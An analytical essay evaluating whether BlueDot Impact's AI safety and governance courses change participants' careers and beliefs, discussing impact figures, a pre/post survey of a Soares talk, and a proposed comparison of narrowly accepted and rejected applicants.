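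BlueDot also claims that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, points out that BlueDot publishes no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. The job advert gave a different figure, about 1,000 graduates in "high-impact jobs" out of more than 5,000 people trained, or at most 20 per cent. Both could be true, since the first covers roles found within six months and the second covers current jobs, but outsiders can't check either.

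The only detailed count is for a different course, the 2022 alignment course. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact* follows the 342 people who received places on it. The organisers judged from the applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they searched for each person online and sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 were by then working on it roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

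Of the 105 participants who went on to work in AI safety, 85 had already wanted to when they applied, and BlueDot claimed only to have helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course, but it counted all 20 in its conclusion.

The difference has a large effect on the apparent value for money. The course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total:

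- £150,000 ÷ 105 ≈ £1,400 for each additional person working on AI safety
- £150,000 ÷ 20 = £7,500 for each person who might not have done so otherwise

Even the higher figure would be a low cost if it were right, but it depends on BlueDot's own judgment of what people would have done without the course. ChatGPT came out between the two counts and made AI safety far better known, so some of the 20 might have become interested anyway. BlueDot could also have underestimated the course's effect, because some of the 85 might have given up on their plans without it.

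No comparable count exists for governance, where it would be harder to decide whom to include. An engineer who joins a safety team has clearly changed fields, but a civil servant who starts advising on frontier models within the same department might never appear in a search of job titles, even if the course had a large effect on that advice.

### People who arrive already convinced

*Governance Course—Week 1 Reflections* is by a participant who took up governance because they were pessimistic about technical alignment and hoped better governance would allow more time. They had already taken an alignment course and a graduate deep learning course at MIT. They were working through Harvard's version of the reading list and already knew much of the first week's material.

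The participant learned a lot about chip manufacturing from a reading on the limits to AI growth, which also made them wonder whether governments could use energy supplies as a lever. But they already had their priorities before the course. They dismissed the part of Buchanan's paper on biased data as mostly irrelevant, because "we have bigger problems to solve", and thought forecasts to 2030 were beside the point because they expected AGI sooner. Asking about their beliefs only at the end of the course would have made it look as if the course had persuaded them.

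How BlueDot recruits participants makes this pattern more likely. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that most people on that alignment course came through referrals, while paid advertising did poorly. The organisers tried more advertising for the next round, and LinkedIn, the cheapest site they tested, cost £228 per accepted applicant. BlueDot has also advertised a self-paced version of the governance course on effective altruism's opportunities board, where many readers will already know the arguments about AI risk.

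Some participants describe a real change. Alexandra Souly, who went on to the UK AI Safety Institute, credited the course with making AI safety a serious interest and prompting a career change. Matthew Bradbury, an economist who now analyses AI risk for the British government, called it the first step. There is no reason to doubt them, but BlueDot chose which testimonials to publish, and people who found the course useless are unlikely to have sent one. Participants can also only guess what they would have done without the course.

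### Measuring a change of mind

Nobody seems to have published a survey of participants' beliefs before and after a governance course. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers 61 people surveyed about the alignment course, but they answered questions about their next steps, and most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. An organiser of another programme, Alignment Jams, offered in a comment to share data on attitudes before and after its events, but only privately.

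The closest published evidence is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of people at a single evening talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

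Before the talk, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Afterwards it was 56.9 per cent. Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer. The effect depended heavily on what they knew beforehand:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
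|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 20 per cent result for experts is weak evidence because it represents only two of ten people. The rest of the table suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade. If that also holds for courses, BlueDot's 2023 version, which began with the case for worrying, had more scope to change minds than the 2026 version, for which BlueDot advises applicants to know something about the risks already.

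Selection had a much larger effect than the talk on another question. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), by Hirabayashi and colleagues, about 40 per cent of students agreed with the same statement. Agreement in the audience was already about 53 points higher than among the students, and it changed by three points during the evening. The comparison is biased against the talk because agreement that starts at 93 per cent can't rise much further, and because AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys. Still, anyone who had surveyed the audience only as it left would have badly overestimated how persuasive Soares was.

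Respondents also knew what the speaker, one of the study's two authors, hoped to hear. They gave their second answers the same evening, so the survey can't show whether the change lasted. A course lasts for weeks and includes debate with other participants, which could strengthen its effects or give people time to find weak points in its arguments.

Hirabayashi and colleagues also found that students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to take extinction risk seriously. The classes may have changed their minds, or worried students may have been more likely to enrol.

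BlueDot's staff want to affect what participants care about. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) describes a "common failure" in which participants did not grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety the organisers thought should motivate them. The organisers rated themselves "okay, but not excellent" on motivation, and better at conveying knowledge. This is evidence that the courses do not reliably convert people. The measure is also imperfect, because organisers could mistake a participant who understood the argument and rejected it for one who missed the point.

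In the last unit of the 2026 course, BlueDot Impact asks participants what they now believe that they didn't a few weeks earlier, and what they believe less strongly. The answers may not reliably show how views changed, because people remember their old opinions badly and participants share their answers with their group as well as with BlueDot. Asking the same questions anonymously before the first unit would take almost no effort.

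### Comparing people on either side of the line

In *How educational courses help build fields*, BlueDot co-founder Jamie Bernardi notes that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so organisers can never know which steps participants took because of the course.

Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes that train people for AI safety work, including BlueDot, and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. All 17 turn away many applicants and, she says, score them numerically, so she proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Because the scores are imprecise, the two groups should be about equally able and motivated. If the accepted group does better later, the programme is probably the reason.

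For a governance course, the study could work as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, the researchers would define success, for example as working on AI policy 18 months after the admission decision.
2. BlueDot would provide past application scores, with applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using them.
3. The researchers would look up what people on both sides of the line were doing, ideally without knowing who had been accepted.
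4. A short survey at the time of application and again 18 months later would measure beliefs, which don't appear on a CV.

Suppose 20 per cent of applicants who were narrowly accepted were working on AI policy, compared with 15 per cent of those narrowly rejected. BlueDot could truthfully advertise the 20 per cent, but the course would have caused only five percentage points of it. A simple comparison would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small. Fellowships with 30 or 60 places would have to pool their data. BlueDot trains thousands of people a year and might have enough applicants on its own, though only those near the admission cutoff would count.

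BlueDot's admissions process could still distort a study that compares accepted and rejected applicants. In 2024 the organisers attributed 92 per cent of rejections to four common mistakes in applications, and most of the people they rejected in 2026 wanted a different kind of course. Those people are a poor comparison for applicants who wanted to regulate frontier models. The reading list is also public, so rejected applicants could study it alone or with one of many local groups. The study would then measure the value of an official place and underestimate the effect of the material.

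An organiser of MATS, a research fellowship, replied to Thomas-Walters that such programmes aim partly to get people into useful work sooner, which a simple count of jobs would miss. Comparing how long each group took to find its first role would address this. Others argued that a few outstanding participants produce most of the benefit, while the study would look only at borderline cases. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. This is plausible, but the study could not test it, so it would provide better evidence on whether a course should expand than on whether it should exist.

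A course does not enlarge the field when a graduate gets a government job that the employer would otherwise have given to an equally good candidate. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that around 80 per cent of the alumni of nine fellowships, including several in policy, were still working in AI safety, but did not establish how many would have been doing so without the fellowship. Such figures would suggest a larger effect if qualified people were scarce than if there were a surplus.

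### One funder at several stages

A course could affect policy even if it only changes which of two equally good candidates gets a job, as long as the two have different views about AI. Critics of philanthropically funded networks worry about this sort of influence. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers said they feared a large survey of expert opinion was biased towards alarm. The article noted that Open Philanthropy had partly funded the organisation behind the survey.

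The same objection applies even more to people who enter government. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* describes how Open Philanthropy also supported individuals preparing for careers in AI policy. One person could therefore take a free BlueDot course, study on a scholarship and join a think tank such as CSET, all with Open Philanthropy funding. An official who heard similar advice from three such people might mistake it for independent agreement.

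Supporters can fairly reply that training people is a normal use of philanthropy, and that governments badly need staff who understand AI. Accepting a grant does not mean sharing all of the donor's opinions. People in this network disagree about open models, export controls and whether to pause development, as the readings in the 2026 course show. They disagree less about whether catastrophic risk should come first, which is the premise critics most want to question.

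The objection applies less to the courses than to scholarships or paid posts. BlueDot publishes its reading lists, does not pay participants to attend and does not place them in government offices. Its career grants are closer to what critics have in mind, and so is its work helping recruiters at partner organisations find promising graduates.

Companies have had some influence too. In Johnian's *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi said in 2023 that BlueDot received input from researchers at OpenAI, among other organisations. OpenAI's staff know things about frontier models that few outsiders know, but they also have an interest in how future regulators learn to view their employer.

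Admissions may matter more than any single reading. BlueDot's preference for people who already work on governing smarter-than-human AI is reasonable for a specialised course, but it could filter out people who doubt that such AI is coming. Surveying applicants' beliefs when they apply would show whether accepted and rejected applicants already differ on that point.
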